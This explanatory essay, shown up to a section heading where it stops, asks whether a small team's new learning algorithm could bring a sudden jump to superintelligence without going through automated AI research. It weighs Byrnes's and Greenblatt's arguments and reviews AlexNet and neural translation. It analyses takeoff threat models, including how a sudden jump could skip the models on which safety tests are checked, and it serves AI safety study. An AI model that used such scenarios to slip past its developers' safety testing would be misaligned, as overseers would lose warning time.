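# Could a new learning algorithm from a small team bypass the automated AI research route to takeoff?

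## What would it mean for a new algorithm to bypass automated AI research?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans by a wide margin in essentially every intellectual task. Most takeoff scenarios begin inside a few very large companies, where AI systems gradually take over the work of improving AI. An older and now less popular idea is that a handful of people find a much better way for machines to learn, and AI capability jumps before this automation is complete. How plausible that is depends a good deal on who made the large advances in AI so far, and with what resources.

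### Learning, training, compute and scaling

Programmers create a modern AI system by writing a learning algorithm, the procedure by which the system improves from data or experience, rather than writing out its rules one by one. The learning algorithm includes the architecture, which is the layout of the system's internal parts, and the training method, which is the rule for adjusting those parts. A better procedure can produce more learning from the same material in the same time. If two pupils spend equal hours on the same list of French words, the one who tests herself and concentrates on the words she missed will usually learn more than the one who rereads the list every evening.

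Training means running the algorithm on data until the system performs well. A spam filter, for example, trains whenever its user marks a message as spam. It gives a little more weight to the words in that message, and after thousands of messages it sorts mail fairly reliably. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, train on vast amounts of text by predicting the next word and adjusting after each error.

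All this adjusting takes arithmetic, and the amount used is called compute. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Compute is a total, not a speed, so a large data centre running for a week can use as much as a much smaller one running for a year.

Scaling means raising capability by using more compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with the same basic algorithm. The pupil who keeps rereading her list, but for three hours a night instead of one, is scaling. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the largest scale of its time, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do now. A better algorithm and a bigger budget can both raise a test score, so we can't tell from the score alone which one raised it.

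### The automated research route

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for takeoff in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects Good's argument with what is now called recursive self-improvement.

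The modern version relies on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers with little human labour. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes the early stage in its *Technical primer* (November 2026). AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. Some experiments reveal a better training method or a way to get more from the same chips. The lab uses these findings to train its next model, which is a better researcher, and the cycle repeats.

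The cycle can repeat without speeding up. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reserves the word "recursive" for gains that increase a system's ability to produce further gains. Suppose the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 months and so on, never passes 24, so any number of generations would fit into two years. If instead the easy findings run out and each generation takes a tenth longer than the last, the models still improve themselves, but more and more slowly.

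Physical limits also matter. Experiments need chips, and a large training run takes weeks or months however clever its designers are. A thousand AI researchers sharing one data centre would spend much of their time waiting to use it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) attaches the condition "given enough compute" to its forecast of a system that designs its successor. Better models can loosen this limit by attracting investment, which buys more chips. *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, treats this as a second feedback loop alongside the automation of research. This loop is slower because it requires building chip factories and power stations.

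By late 2026, AI research was partly automated, although people still set the research priorities. Salvaggio reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two.

The automated research route favours large labs, because the best models make the best automated researchers and more chips allow more experiments. If takeoff happens this way, it should start at one of the frontier labs, whose locations governments already know.

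### The bypass route and its four parts

A new algorithm would bypass automated AI research if a few people, without the help of automated AI researchers, found a learning algorithm so much better than existing ones that a system trained with it far surpassed the frontier labs' products. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) defends a strong version of this scenario, in which perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work separate the first impressive results from superintelligence.

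The claim is really four claims, and evidence can bear on each of them separately:

1. A small team makes the discovery. A small team is about ten people or fewer doing the founding work, whether inside a large company or outside one. The founding work is the idea and its first convincing demonstration, so the hundreds of engineers who later refine it do not count.
2. The gain is a step change, a jump in measured capability worth several years of the previous trend.
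3. The gain does not need frontier-scale compute, so that people without a giant data centre can obtain it.
4. The discovery arrives before automated AI research would have made it.

Any of these claims can hold while another fails, which would change the scenario. An eight-person team might find an algorithm that helps only when run on a hundred thousand chips. The team would then have to join a frontier lab or sell to one, and the discovery would feed the automated research route instead of bypassing it. A cheap but small gain would be one of many improvements that labs absorb every year. If a cheap step change comes only after AI systems already do most of the research, those systems will probably find it. Someone who gave each claim even odds, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole scenario a one in sixteen chance, or about 6%.

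Past AI breakthroughs can provide evidence on the first three claims, because papers list their authors, benchmark results are recorded, and researchers can often estimate how much compute a training run used. The claim about timing is harder to test because automated researchers weren't competing to make those breakthroughs, so we can't tell from history who would have made them first.

Timing also complicates the definition, because almost every researcher now works with AI assistance. Byrnes expects language models to help researchers find a new algorithm much as Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, have helped before. On that view, a team that uses coding assistants still makes a human discovery. The line could reasonably be drawn at what the AI Security Institute describes as current practice, in which people decide what to work on and judge which results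 to pursue. If five people set ten thousand agents to propose, test and select ideas among themselves, the research is automated, and it would be misleading to count the result as a small team's discovery.

It also matters whether the team works inside a frontier lab. An independent small team has no access to such a lab's compute, data or staff. A team of the same size inside a lab can ask for a full-scale test of its idea, use colleagues' unpublished results and bring in fifty engineers once the idea looks promising. Its discovery also goes through whatever security and safety reviews the company has. An independent team has only the hardware it can buy or rent, and no one else needs to know what it is doing. So if many past discoveries came from small teams at Google, that would be good evidence that small teams can make large discoveries, but much weaker evidence that independent ones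 can.

A team that leaves a large company may still depend on it. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several other senior researchers left to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Google is supplying it with backing and computing power. Even if Discovery Loop employs few people, a breakthrough there would come from a team that uses a frontier lab's hardware and is trying to automate research.

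### Fast and discontinuous progress

A takeoff is fast if capability rises quickly, and discontinuous if people could not have extrapolated the rise from earlier data. Discussions of takeoff often treat the two as the same. *Takeoff* compares continuity to a measure of surprise because it depends on what people could have predicted.

A takeoff can be fast without any discontinuity. Imagine that automated research makes capability double in a year, then in a month, then in a week. That would be extremely fast, but anyone who plotted the points could see the curve bending upwards and project it forward. The opposite case is just as coherent. A new algorithm might add five years' worth of progress in an afternoon, after which improvement resumes at its old pace. The jump would surprise everybody, and the takeoff could still last for years. (Slow is a relative term in this literature. The alignment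 researcher Paul Christiano, whom the textbook cites, likens a slow takeoff to an industrial revolution that runs ten to a hundred times faster than the first.)

The bypass claim is about a sudden jump in capability, which would not automatically start a fast takeoff. For that, the jump would have to either land close to superintelligence or produce a system good enough at AI research to set off the self-improvement loop that the new algorithm was supposed to bypass. A jump that ended well short of both would be remarkable in the history of AI, but it would not be a takeoff.

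The distinction affects warning time, the interval between the first clear public sign of a dangerous capability and its arrival. In a fast but continuous takeoff, signs appear but people have little time to act on them. A discontinuity may come without any signs, even if progress is slow afterwards. Developers can also rely more on their safety tests when progress is continuous, because a test that works on this year's model has a fair chance of working on a slightly stronger one. A sudden jump skips the intermediate models on which developers would have found the tests' faults.

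### Measuring a step change

Calling something a breakthrough is easy, so the claim needs a yardstick. The research group AI Impacts built one while looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology, from bridge spans to explosives. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived, compared with what the previous trend would have predicted. The calculation takes the progress since the last data point, divides it by the previous yearly rate, and subtracts the years that actually went by:

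size of jump in years = (new score − last score) ÷ previous yearly gain − years elapsed

Suppose a hypothetical test of scientific reasoning is scored in points with no upper limit. The best AI system at the start scores 320, and the best four years later scores 400, a gain of 20 points a year. Two years after that, a system with a new learning algorithm scores 560. At the old rate, that 160-point gain would have taken eight years instead of two, so the new system has arrived six years early and counts as a step change.

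The size of the jump depends on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. The rise from 320 to 400 also fits growth of about 5.7% a year, and at that rate the rise from 400 to 560 would take about six years instead of eight, which shrinks the jump to four years. The steepness of the trend matters even more. If scores had already been climbing by 80 points a year, a gain of 160 points in two years would be exactly on trend, and the same algorithm would not be a step change. So the more automated research steepens the trend, the larger a discovery a small team has to make to stand out from it.

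AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* adds some safeguards. A trend needs at least two earlier data points (the invented example has exactly two), and researchers call a jump robust only if they judge it a clear departure from an established pattern. Because the method subtracts elapsed years, a field that stagnates for a decade and then returns to its trend all at once doesn't count as discontinuous. The result can still depend on the measure chosen. Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they improved energy per dollar.

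AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one robust jump of a hundred years or more of progress in 12 of them. It chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general should be lower. The smallest jump it counts is ten years of progress at once. No chess program between 1984 and 2018 reached that threshold, and neither did AlexNet, the image-recognition system that drew wide attention to neural networks in 2012. The evidence on AlexNet is limited because only two years of earlier competition scores were available for comparison.

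Ten years is a high threshold for AI, where a lead of three or four years could decide which company or country has the strongest systems. "Several years" fits the question better, but more events will qualify as step changes than under AI Impacts' ten-year standard.

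## Why do some researchers expect a small team to reach superintelligence first?

The people who take the bypass route most seriously expect a jump far larger than several years of progress, which would already be a step change. They think a new learning algorithm could go from an academic curiosity to superintelligence before most of the world had heard of it.

### Yudkowsky, Christiano and sudden algorithms

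The idea comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. In his typical scenario, a small team builds an unimpressive program that improves itself into a superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little hardware. Most of the progress comes from self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought human brains, and human institutions even more so, were so inefficient that an AI would soon be much better at AI research than people.

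Paul Christiano argued the other side in a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. He expects gradual change, with the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year. On this view, a powerful algorithm normally has weaker predecessors, because people look for valuable methods early to make money from them. Christiano has also pointed out that AI projects now cost billions, so the question of whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion has replaced the older one of whether nine people could take over the world.

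In an online exchange about sudden progress, one participant offered sorting as an example of a leap. Bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring items, needs about 500 billion comparisons to put a list of a million items in order. Merge sort, which John von Neumann wrote down in 1945, needs about 20 million. Another participant guessed that leaps had produced only about a tenth of the progress on algorithmic problems people care about, counting every tenfold improvement equally. The first participant then conceded that ideas can arrive suddenly but performance rarely does, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and more ideas. Byrnes in effect argues that the right learning algorithm would need very little of any of these.

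### The human brain as proof

*Foom & Doom 1* starts from the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as one more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts with almost no knowledge. The size of the genome gives this some support. Human DNA has about three billion letters, or some 750 megabytes of information, while the brain has on the order of a hundred trillion connections. The genome is too small to specify the finished wiring, so it must encode rules for growing the brain and for learning.

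Those rules can't have changed much since the human and chimpanzee lines split, yet people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and fully general way of learning exists, because eight billion human brains already use it. A person steering an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better within a few hours. By contrast, Byrnes expects that a language-model company that wanted an AI restaurant manager would have to collect large numbers of restaurateurs' emails or build a simulated restaurant for training.

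Some critics doubt that the cortex has anything AI researchers lack. One commenter on the essay thinks that it builds a predictive model of the world in roughly the same way as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. If so, the missing ingredients are in deeper parts of the brain, and engineers could add them to a language model without replacing it. Byrnes answers that AI researchers already know about those ingredients, such as feedback loops and learning from rewards, and use them wherever they help. Neuroscientists can't settle this yet, because Byrnes himself says that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and until one is established, nobody can show how simple the cortex's algorithm is.

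Critics also argue that because evolution accumulates small, helpful changes, the brain's algorithm should consist of many steps that were each useful at the time. If there are twenty, researchers might find five, build something moderately clever, and then spend years looking for the other fifteen. The commenter who proposed this allowed that a single step might supply most of the value. Another commenter replied that copying a machine differs from inventing it. Engineers arrived at the modern steam engine through a series of cruder engines, but someone who copies one piece by piece may get no motion until the last piece is in place.

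Byrnes accepts that partial versions would exist, but he thinks they would be worse than language models at nearly everything people care about, so few people would see them as the beginnings of superintelligence. Superintelligence could then still arrive suddenly, but the small team's role may be smaller. If most of the twenty steps come before anyone is impressed, a large and scattered research community may have found them over decades, with the small team supplying only the last few.

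### Whether language models can get there

If language models can reach superintelligence themselves, a new algorithm may have nothing to bypass. Byrnes believes they never will, though *Foom & Doom 1* contains no full argument for this. In 2025, he gave the example that no existing AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. One reader objected that hardly any humans could do that either. Byrnes replied that he had deliberately picked something far out of reach, for people who think an AI that passes every exam has nothing left to learn.

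Byrnes thinks language models are limited because they get most of their power from imitation learning, which means learning to reproduce what people have written. This gives them broad abilities quickly, but he thinks it naturally limits them to what people already know. Children can go beyond what they have examples of. For instance, deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language with its own grammar, though they had no grammatical language around them. Byrnes is confident that a language model trained without any grammatical text would never do the same.

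The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) raises a related doubt in *The sample efficiency black hole*. He finds it unclear whether models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data in recent years, or have instead received far more and better data. But comparisons with people can mislead, because a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects and other people move. AI companies have also stopped relying on imitation alone. They reward models for correct answers to math and programming problems, including answers reached through solutions that nobody has written down.

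Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply to Byrnes. If AI reaches human level before 2035, Greenblatt thinks there is about a 65% chance that language models will have got there more or less by scaling. He puts the chance of superintelligence coming about that way at only about 30%, and says he is more confused about that number. But he thinks takeoff would probably be gradual even if Byrnes is right that AI needs a different algorithm.

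### From seemingly irrelevant to superintelligence

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the final stage of the work, which begins once the new method can, for example, help with AI research or open up a large market. Until then, Byrnes expects the method to resemble probabilistic programming today, a niche field with some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses. Ten people could do thirty person-years of work in three years. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to takeoff, puts the same stage at millions of person-years.

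The estimate is so low partly because the new system would not learn by imitation. It would have to reach human understanding from scratch, and Byrnes thinks any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would already have kept it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. Once it got that far, its developers could make it larger, run it faster, copy it and merge what the copies had learned. If they got stuck, they could look for hints in about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

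Byrnes also argues that a gradual rise would require some bottleneck, and he can't think of one. It would have to let the new method impress people but then hold it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments.

Greenblatt suggests that an early version of the algorithm might be inefficient, needing a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top human experts. If researchers cut the requirement tenfold every year, which would be very quick by the standards of language models, they would still need three years to close that gap. Improvement could take years even if the algorithm's core is simple. Greenblatt thinks a thirty-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, yet the field took many years of research to get from that core to today's systems.

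An inefficient early version of the algorithm would also favour whoever has the most chips. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could eventually train a human-level system. Greenblatt expects someone with a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and to do so more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on such a card. In that case, the new algorithm would contribute to the automated research route.

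Byrnes returned to the question of efficiency in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), where he sides with a view he associates with Christiano: once machine-learning researchers try to do something, they quickly approach the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. A thousandfold gap in efficiency would then close quickly or never open. He thinks the history of language models supports this view, but doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence.

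Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with what they already have. They could attach an early version to a language model, or train it on human writing as well as on its own experience. Either would yield useful products sooner and make the rise less steep. Byrnes thinks that imitation would get in the way. He gives the example of Alice, who asks Bob what he means when he says something she doesn't understand. A device in her head that made her repeat his words would only hinder her. He adds that a mixture that did no better than a language model would not contradict his estimate, which covers only the period after the new method can do things that language models can't.

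Greenblatt's argument is stronger than Byrnes's. Repeating Bob's words is a crude way to use human data, and language models already do more than that, since training on miscellaneous computer code improves their performance in quite different settings. A company with a promising algorithm and trillions of words of text would have a strong reason to look for a way to combine them. It might fail, but Byrnes's argument holds only if everyone who tries this fails.

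### Takeoff within two years, without self-improvement

*Foom & Doom 1* gives a range of zero to two calendar years for the same stretch. Fitting thirty person-years into two years would take fifteen people, so the top of the person-year range requires slightly more than a small team, but most of the range does not.

Training could upset this schedule if it were as slow as human development, which takes about twenty years. Byrnes assumes that an AI could gain experience at least a hundred times as fast as a person, through quicker processing and many copies learning in parallel. A hundredfold speedup would cut twenty years to about ten weeks, and he expects training to take a couple of weeks. At the low end of the estimate, the system becomes impressive and superintelligent in the same week, during a single training run. Cautious developers could prolong the process by months at most, and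 only if they were well ahead of everyone else and had kept the algorithm secret.

None of this requires the AI to improve itself. Byrnes explains why with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

A system's rate of improvement is optimisation power (the effort and skill that go into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). If both start at 100, the rate is 1. Automated research might raise optimisation power to 10,000 while the remaining problems become ten times harder, raising recalcitrance to 1,000. The rate is then 10. In Byrnes's scenario, optimisation power stays at 100, but the new algorithm is so easy to improve that recalcitrance drops to 10. This also gives a rate of 10, without automated research.

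Self-improvement could still happen near the end, but Byrnes thinks it would only shorten a period that was already short. He disagrees with Yudkowsky on this because he thinks an AI that could do excellent AI research would already have the general competence that would make it formidable at everything else, so the critical part would be over.

Greenblatt disagrees, and gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s (a type of Nvidia data-centre chip) will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. That scenario is much stricter than two years and thirty person-years, so the 3% doesn't cover everything Byrnes describes. Greenblatt puts the chance of a sudden algorithmic jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and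 about 20% at any time before superintelligence. He thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility.

Events so far have moved Greenblatt slightly towards expecting a gradual takeoff. People who expected one correctly predicted enormous investment in AI, while Yudkowsky's scenario implied little about investment either way. Greenblatt treats this as evidence of about two to one for a gradual takeoff. Someone who had given a sudden takeoff a 50% chance would lower that to about 33%, and someone who had started at 90% would lower it to about 82%.

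### Why nobody has found it already

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that an algorithm this valuable ought to have attracted somebody by now. Byrnes concedes that extremely profitable breakthroughs rarely sit unclaimed for years, but it does happen. Suitcases went without wheels for a long time, and the torpedo bat, a baseball bat with its thickest part moved closer to the hands, caught on only in 2025. Bitcoin could also have come earlier. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework.

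These cases show that a simple idea can arrive late. They are less helpful for judging a field as crowded as AI, which receives billions of dollars a year, because far less money went into improving suitcases. Nuclear chain reactions are a closer comparison because the stakes were enormous, but they required advances in physics first. Byrnes uses this point to support his case, suggesting that a similar gap in understanding may be holding back the next learning algorithm. That is possible, but it also makes the objection hard to confirm or refute because nobody can say what the gap is.

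Another of Byrnes's examples, the Riemann hypothesis, has changed since he wrote. It is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and it carried a $1 million prize. Byrnes supposed that nobody had solved it because it was just hard. He argued that even billions of dollars might not have helped, and that the proof could still turn out to be elegant in hindsight. As late as August 2026, neither people nor AI had made any progress on it, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

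On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that checks of all 175,187 files, including one with a separately written checking program, found no errors.

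The proof weakens the part of Byrnes's example that matters most to the case for small teams. Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis to suggest that money and effort may not be enough to solve a problem. Spending did lead to a solution, although companies had spent the money on general-purpose AI and not on number theory. Very few people were involved, since Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied many of the decisive steps, but they had a frontier lab's model. If the next learning algorithm is like the Riemann hypothesis, the person most likely to find it is a researcher at a large lab with early access to its best AI.

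The proof also weakens the idea that language models can't go beyond what people already know. Byrnes could reply that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check each step and report errors to the model. No such checker exists for founding a company. Learning algorithms fall in between, since researchers can measure how well one works, but only by running it.

In another respect, the example is now stronger. The problem had gone unsolved for more than 160 years, then was solved three months after experts saw no progress on it. So a long wait for a better learning algorithm is weak evidence that the wait will continue.

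We don't yet know whether the proof is simple in hindsight. The original was about 17 million lines of Lean, and the written version was 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Within five days, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude had cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines. People still can't read the shortened proof as they would an ordinary one. Rubinstein's 265-page guide relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove, and the short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) omits an essential arithmetic bound.

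### Which premises past breakthroughs can test

To learn whether the cortex runs a single simple algorithm, neuroscientists would have to find out what its layers do, and the convincing test would be a simulation that learns roughly as people do. Past AI breakthroughs can't settle the question. Future experiments will have to test whether language models lack something essential. If a language model founds and runs a large company unaided, or masters an unfamiliar trade on the job as a person would, Byrnes is wrong about the limits of these models.

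History is more useful for the dispute between Byrnes and Greenblatt over the last stretch of development. Greenblatt's account gains support if earlier algorithms usually had weak but useful forerunners, first worked only on the largest computers of their day, or needed hundreds of people to make them practical. Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years looks less outlandish if small teams instead took obscure methods past the best existing systems in a year or two, on hardware many people could afford. Even then, the evidence would cover only progress below general human ability, because no learning algorithm has yet gone from there to superintelligence.

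## What did small teams change in image recognition and translation?

Image recognition and machine translation are the two clearest cases in which a small team's method displaced the leading approach. In both, the method was a neural network, a learning system made of layers of simple connected units called neurons. Most specialists had dismissed neural networks or used them only as components of other systems. Once the networks started outperforming other methods, nearly everyone switched within about two years.

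### How AlexNet worked

In October 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won an annual contest for programs that label photographs. A program could offer five labels for each photograph from a list of 1,000, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The team's system, AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

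*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a convolutional network. Such a network slides small filters across a picture, and each filter responds to one pattern wherever it appears. AlexNet's first layer learned filters for edges at various angles and for blobs of colour. Four more convolutional layers combined these into more complicated patterns, and three final layers turned the result into a probability for each label.

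Most vision researchers at the time designed such pattern detectors by hand. AlexNet learned its own through backpropagation, which calculates how each connection affects the network's error, so that training can adjust the connections to reduce it. The team trained the network's 60 million parameters on 1.2 million labelled photographs, going through the full set about 90 times. This took five to six days on two GTX 580s, graphics cards sold mainly to gamers.

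AlexNet's winning score came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were also trained on a much larger set of photographs. A single network trained on two consumer graphics cards, using only the contest's photographs, had an error of 18.2%. That was 8 percentage points lower than the runner-up's error, compared with 10.9 points lower for the seven-network average.

### What was old, what was new and what had been missing

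Much of the design was decades old. Kunihiko Fukushima had proposed a network with this kind of layered structure by 1980, and several groups showed in the 1980s that backpropagation could train networks with more than one layer. Yann LeCun combined the two, and according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, his networks performed well on practical tasks such as reading handwriting. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had already trained convolutional networks on graphics cards in 2011, and a year later their networks came close to human accuracy on handwritten digits.

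The newer parts helped a large network train quickly and stopped it from memorising its training photographs. AlexNet's neurons output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. A smaller test network with these neurons reached a given error rate six times as fast as one with traditional neurons. Hinton and a colleague had published on them in 2010.

Dropout was newer still, introduced by Hinton's group only months before the contest. At each training step it switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers, so no neuron can depend on particular others being there. AlexNet needed it because the network was so large that, without dropout, it did much worse on new photographs than on those it had trained on. The team also tested several smaller changes, such as spreading a bigger network over two cards, which each lowered the top-5 error by 0.3 to 1.2 points.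 AlexNet's lead came from a good combination of many parts rather than any single trick.

Better algorithms would have helped in the 1980s too. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network and added modern techniques, including dropout. The error fell by more than half with no extra data or compute. But those techniques would not have produced AlexNet in 1989. The paper puts AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would have taken roughly 1,500 years on a fast workstation of about 1990 doing ten million operations a second.

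Labelled image collections were also small until shortly before AlexNet, typically holding tens of thousands of images. The contest drew on ImageNet, a collection of 15 million images in about 22,000 categories that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built with help from paid online workers. According to Understanding AI, Li has recalled that people did not believe in data at the time. In an epilogue to a later reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues called the dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

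The Toronto team won in 2012 because it had a better method than its rivals, who had the same photographs and could have bought the same graphics cards. Data and hardware explain why nobody built AlexNet in 1990, but the comparison with the 2012 rivals matters more for the bypass route, since a small team today would also start with data and chips that other people already have.

AlexNet supports Byrnes in some ways and Greenblatt in others. Three people at a university, working as an independent small team, used an unfashionable method to beat the rest of the field on hardware that a student could afford. But the method had weak but useful forerunners, as Greenblatt would expect, and it succeeded only once more compute was available. Greenblatt's point that a compute-hungry algorithm favours whoever has the most chips is only a tendency, because Google had more chips in 2012 than the three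 people in Toronto who built AlexNet.

### The error trend before and after 2012

The best top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010, the contest's first year, and still above 25% in 2011. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses the 16.4% that AlexNet achieved without the extra photographs, and finds that it was three years ahead of this short trend if the trend is a straight line in the error rate. The lead grows to four years on a logarithmic scale and to six if the measure is one divided by the error rate. These alternatives make sense because cutting the error from 2% to 1% is much harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%.

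According to KubeDojo's *The ImageNet Smash*, the best error rate on ImageNet fell from 16.4% to 6.7% between 2012 and 2014, or about 36% a year, roughly the same proportion as in 2012 itself. AlexNet therefore started a much steeper trend, rather than adding a few years of progress before the old pace resumed. The error rate soon approached 5.1%, the figure that AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives for a careful human labeller.

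Other people produced most of that later progress. The vast majority of contest entries used deep convolutional networks by 2013, and almost all did by 2014. In March 2013, five months after the contest, Google bought the company that the three Toronto researchers had founded. Within a few years Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were widely using similar networks.

Algorithms also kept improving. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 44. The required compute had halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a halving every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

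The two estimates differ partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target by later standards. Old methods can often reach an easy target with a bit more compute but may need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, so a hard target makes the newer algorithm look far better. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the choice of target can change the estimated speed of algorithmic progress about tenfold.

They also divide the credit for progress between algorithms, compute and data. To compare two systems, they swap in the newer system's algorithm, compute and data one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much predicted accuracy rises with each swap. Algorithms get about 65% of the credit for the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 2015 network by four Microsoft researchers, and compute gets the other 35%. Scaling gets more of the credit for the progress from AlexNet to ViT-e, a far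 larger and later network, with 44% going to compute, 15% to data and 42% to algorithms.

We can't tell from any of these figures whether the algorithmic gains came from a few big ideas or hundreds of small ones. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of algorithmic progress in their model because they had too little data to estimate anything more complicated.

Hardly anyone expected AlexNet's jump in image recognition accuracy in 2012. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Supporters of neural networks had some evidence, such as near-human results on handwritten digits, but nobody seems to have published a forecast of the jump. In the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues did make a good prediction about the following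 years, which was that faster graphics cards and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results.

### Two translation papers in September 2014

Sutskever's next major result, at Google, was in translation. The leading systems were phrase-based, meaning they cut a sentence into short phrases, looked up likely translations in statistics gathered from human translators' work, and assembled the pieces using many separately tuned components. Researchers had tried neural networks in the 1990s with little success. *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) dates their rise to two decades later, when hardware could handle models with millions of parameters. In the meantime, neural networks were mostly used to score or re-rank the output of phrase-based systems.

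In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Vinyals and Le replaced the many parts of earlier translation systems with two networks. One condenses the source sentence into 8,000 numbers, and the other uses those numbers to write the translation word by word. Both are long short-term memory networks, a 1997 design that helps a network retain information over many steps.

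The team measured success with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. When the team fed in each English sentence backwards, the score rose from 25.9 to 30.6, probably because the first words of the English sentence were then close to the first words of the French one. Five networks trained this way, averaged together, scored 34.8, ahead of a standard phrase-based system at 33.3 but behind the best existing system at 37.0. Training took about ten days on a single machine with eight graphics cards.

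The other paper came from three academics. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that a fixed set of numbers was too small for a long sentence, much as a single index card is too small for the notes on a long book. Their solution was attention, which later became the core of the transformer. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for every source word. Before it writes each new word, it takes a weighted average of them:

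context for output word i = sum over all source words j of (weight of j for i × numbers for j)

The weights for each output word add up to 1, and the network learns how to set them. In one example, it translated "European Economic Area" into French. It put most of the weight on "Area" when writing "zone", then worked backward through "Economic" and "European", because the French phrase reverses the English word order.

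Bahdanau and colleagues also ran an unusually well-controlled test of attention. They trained two networks on the same data and the same type of graphics card, one without attention for 108 hours and one with it for 111 hours. The network without attention scored 17.8, and the one with it scored 26.8. Longer training raised the second score to 28.5, still well below the standard phrase-based system, largely because the network's vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, it scored slightly higher than the phrase-based system, 36.2 against 35.6.

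Translation is therefore a better example than AlexNet of a field held back by the lack of an algorithm. Faster hardware was also necessary, but the data had been available for years in sources such as the proceedings of the European Parliament and the United Nations. The phrase-based system in Bahdanau and colleagues' comparison was even trained on an extra 418 million words of text.

### From the laboratory to Google Translate

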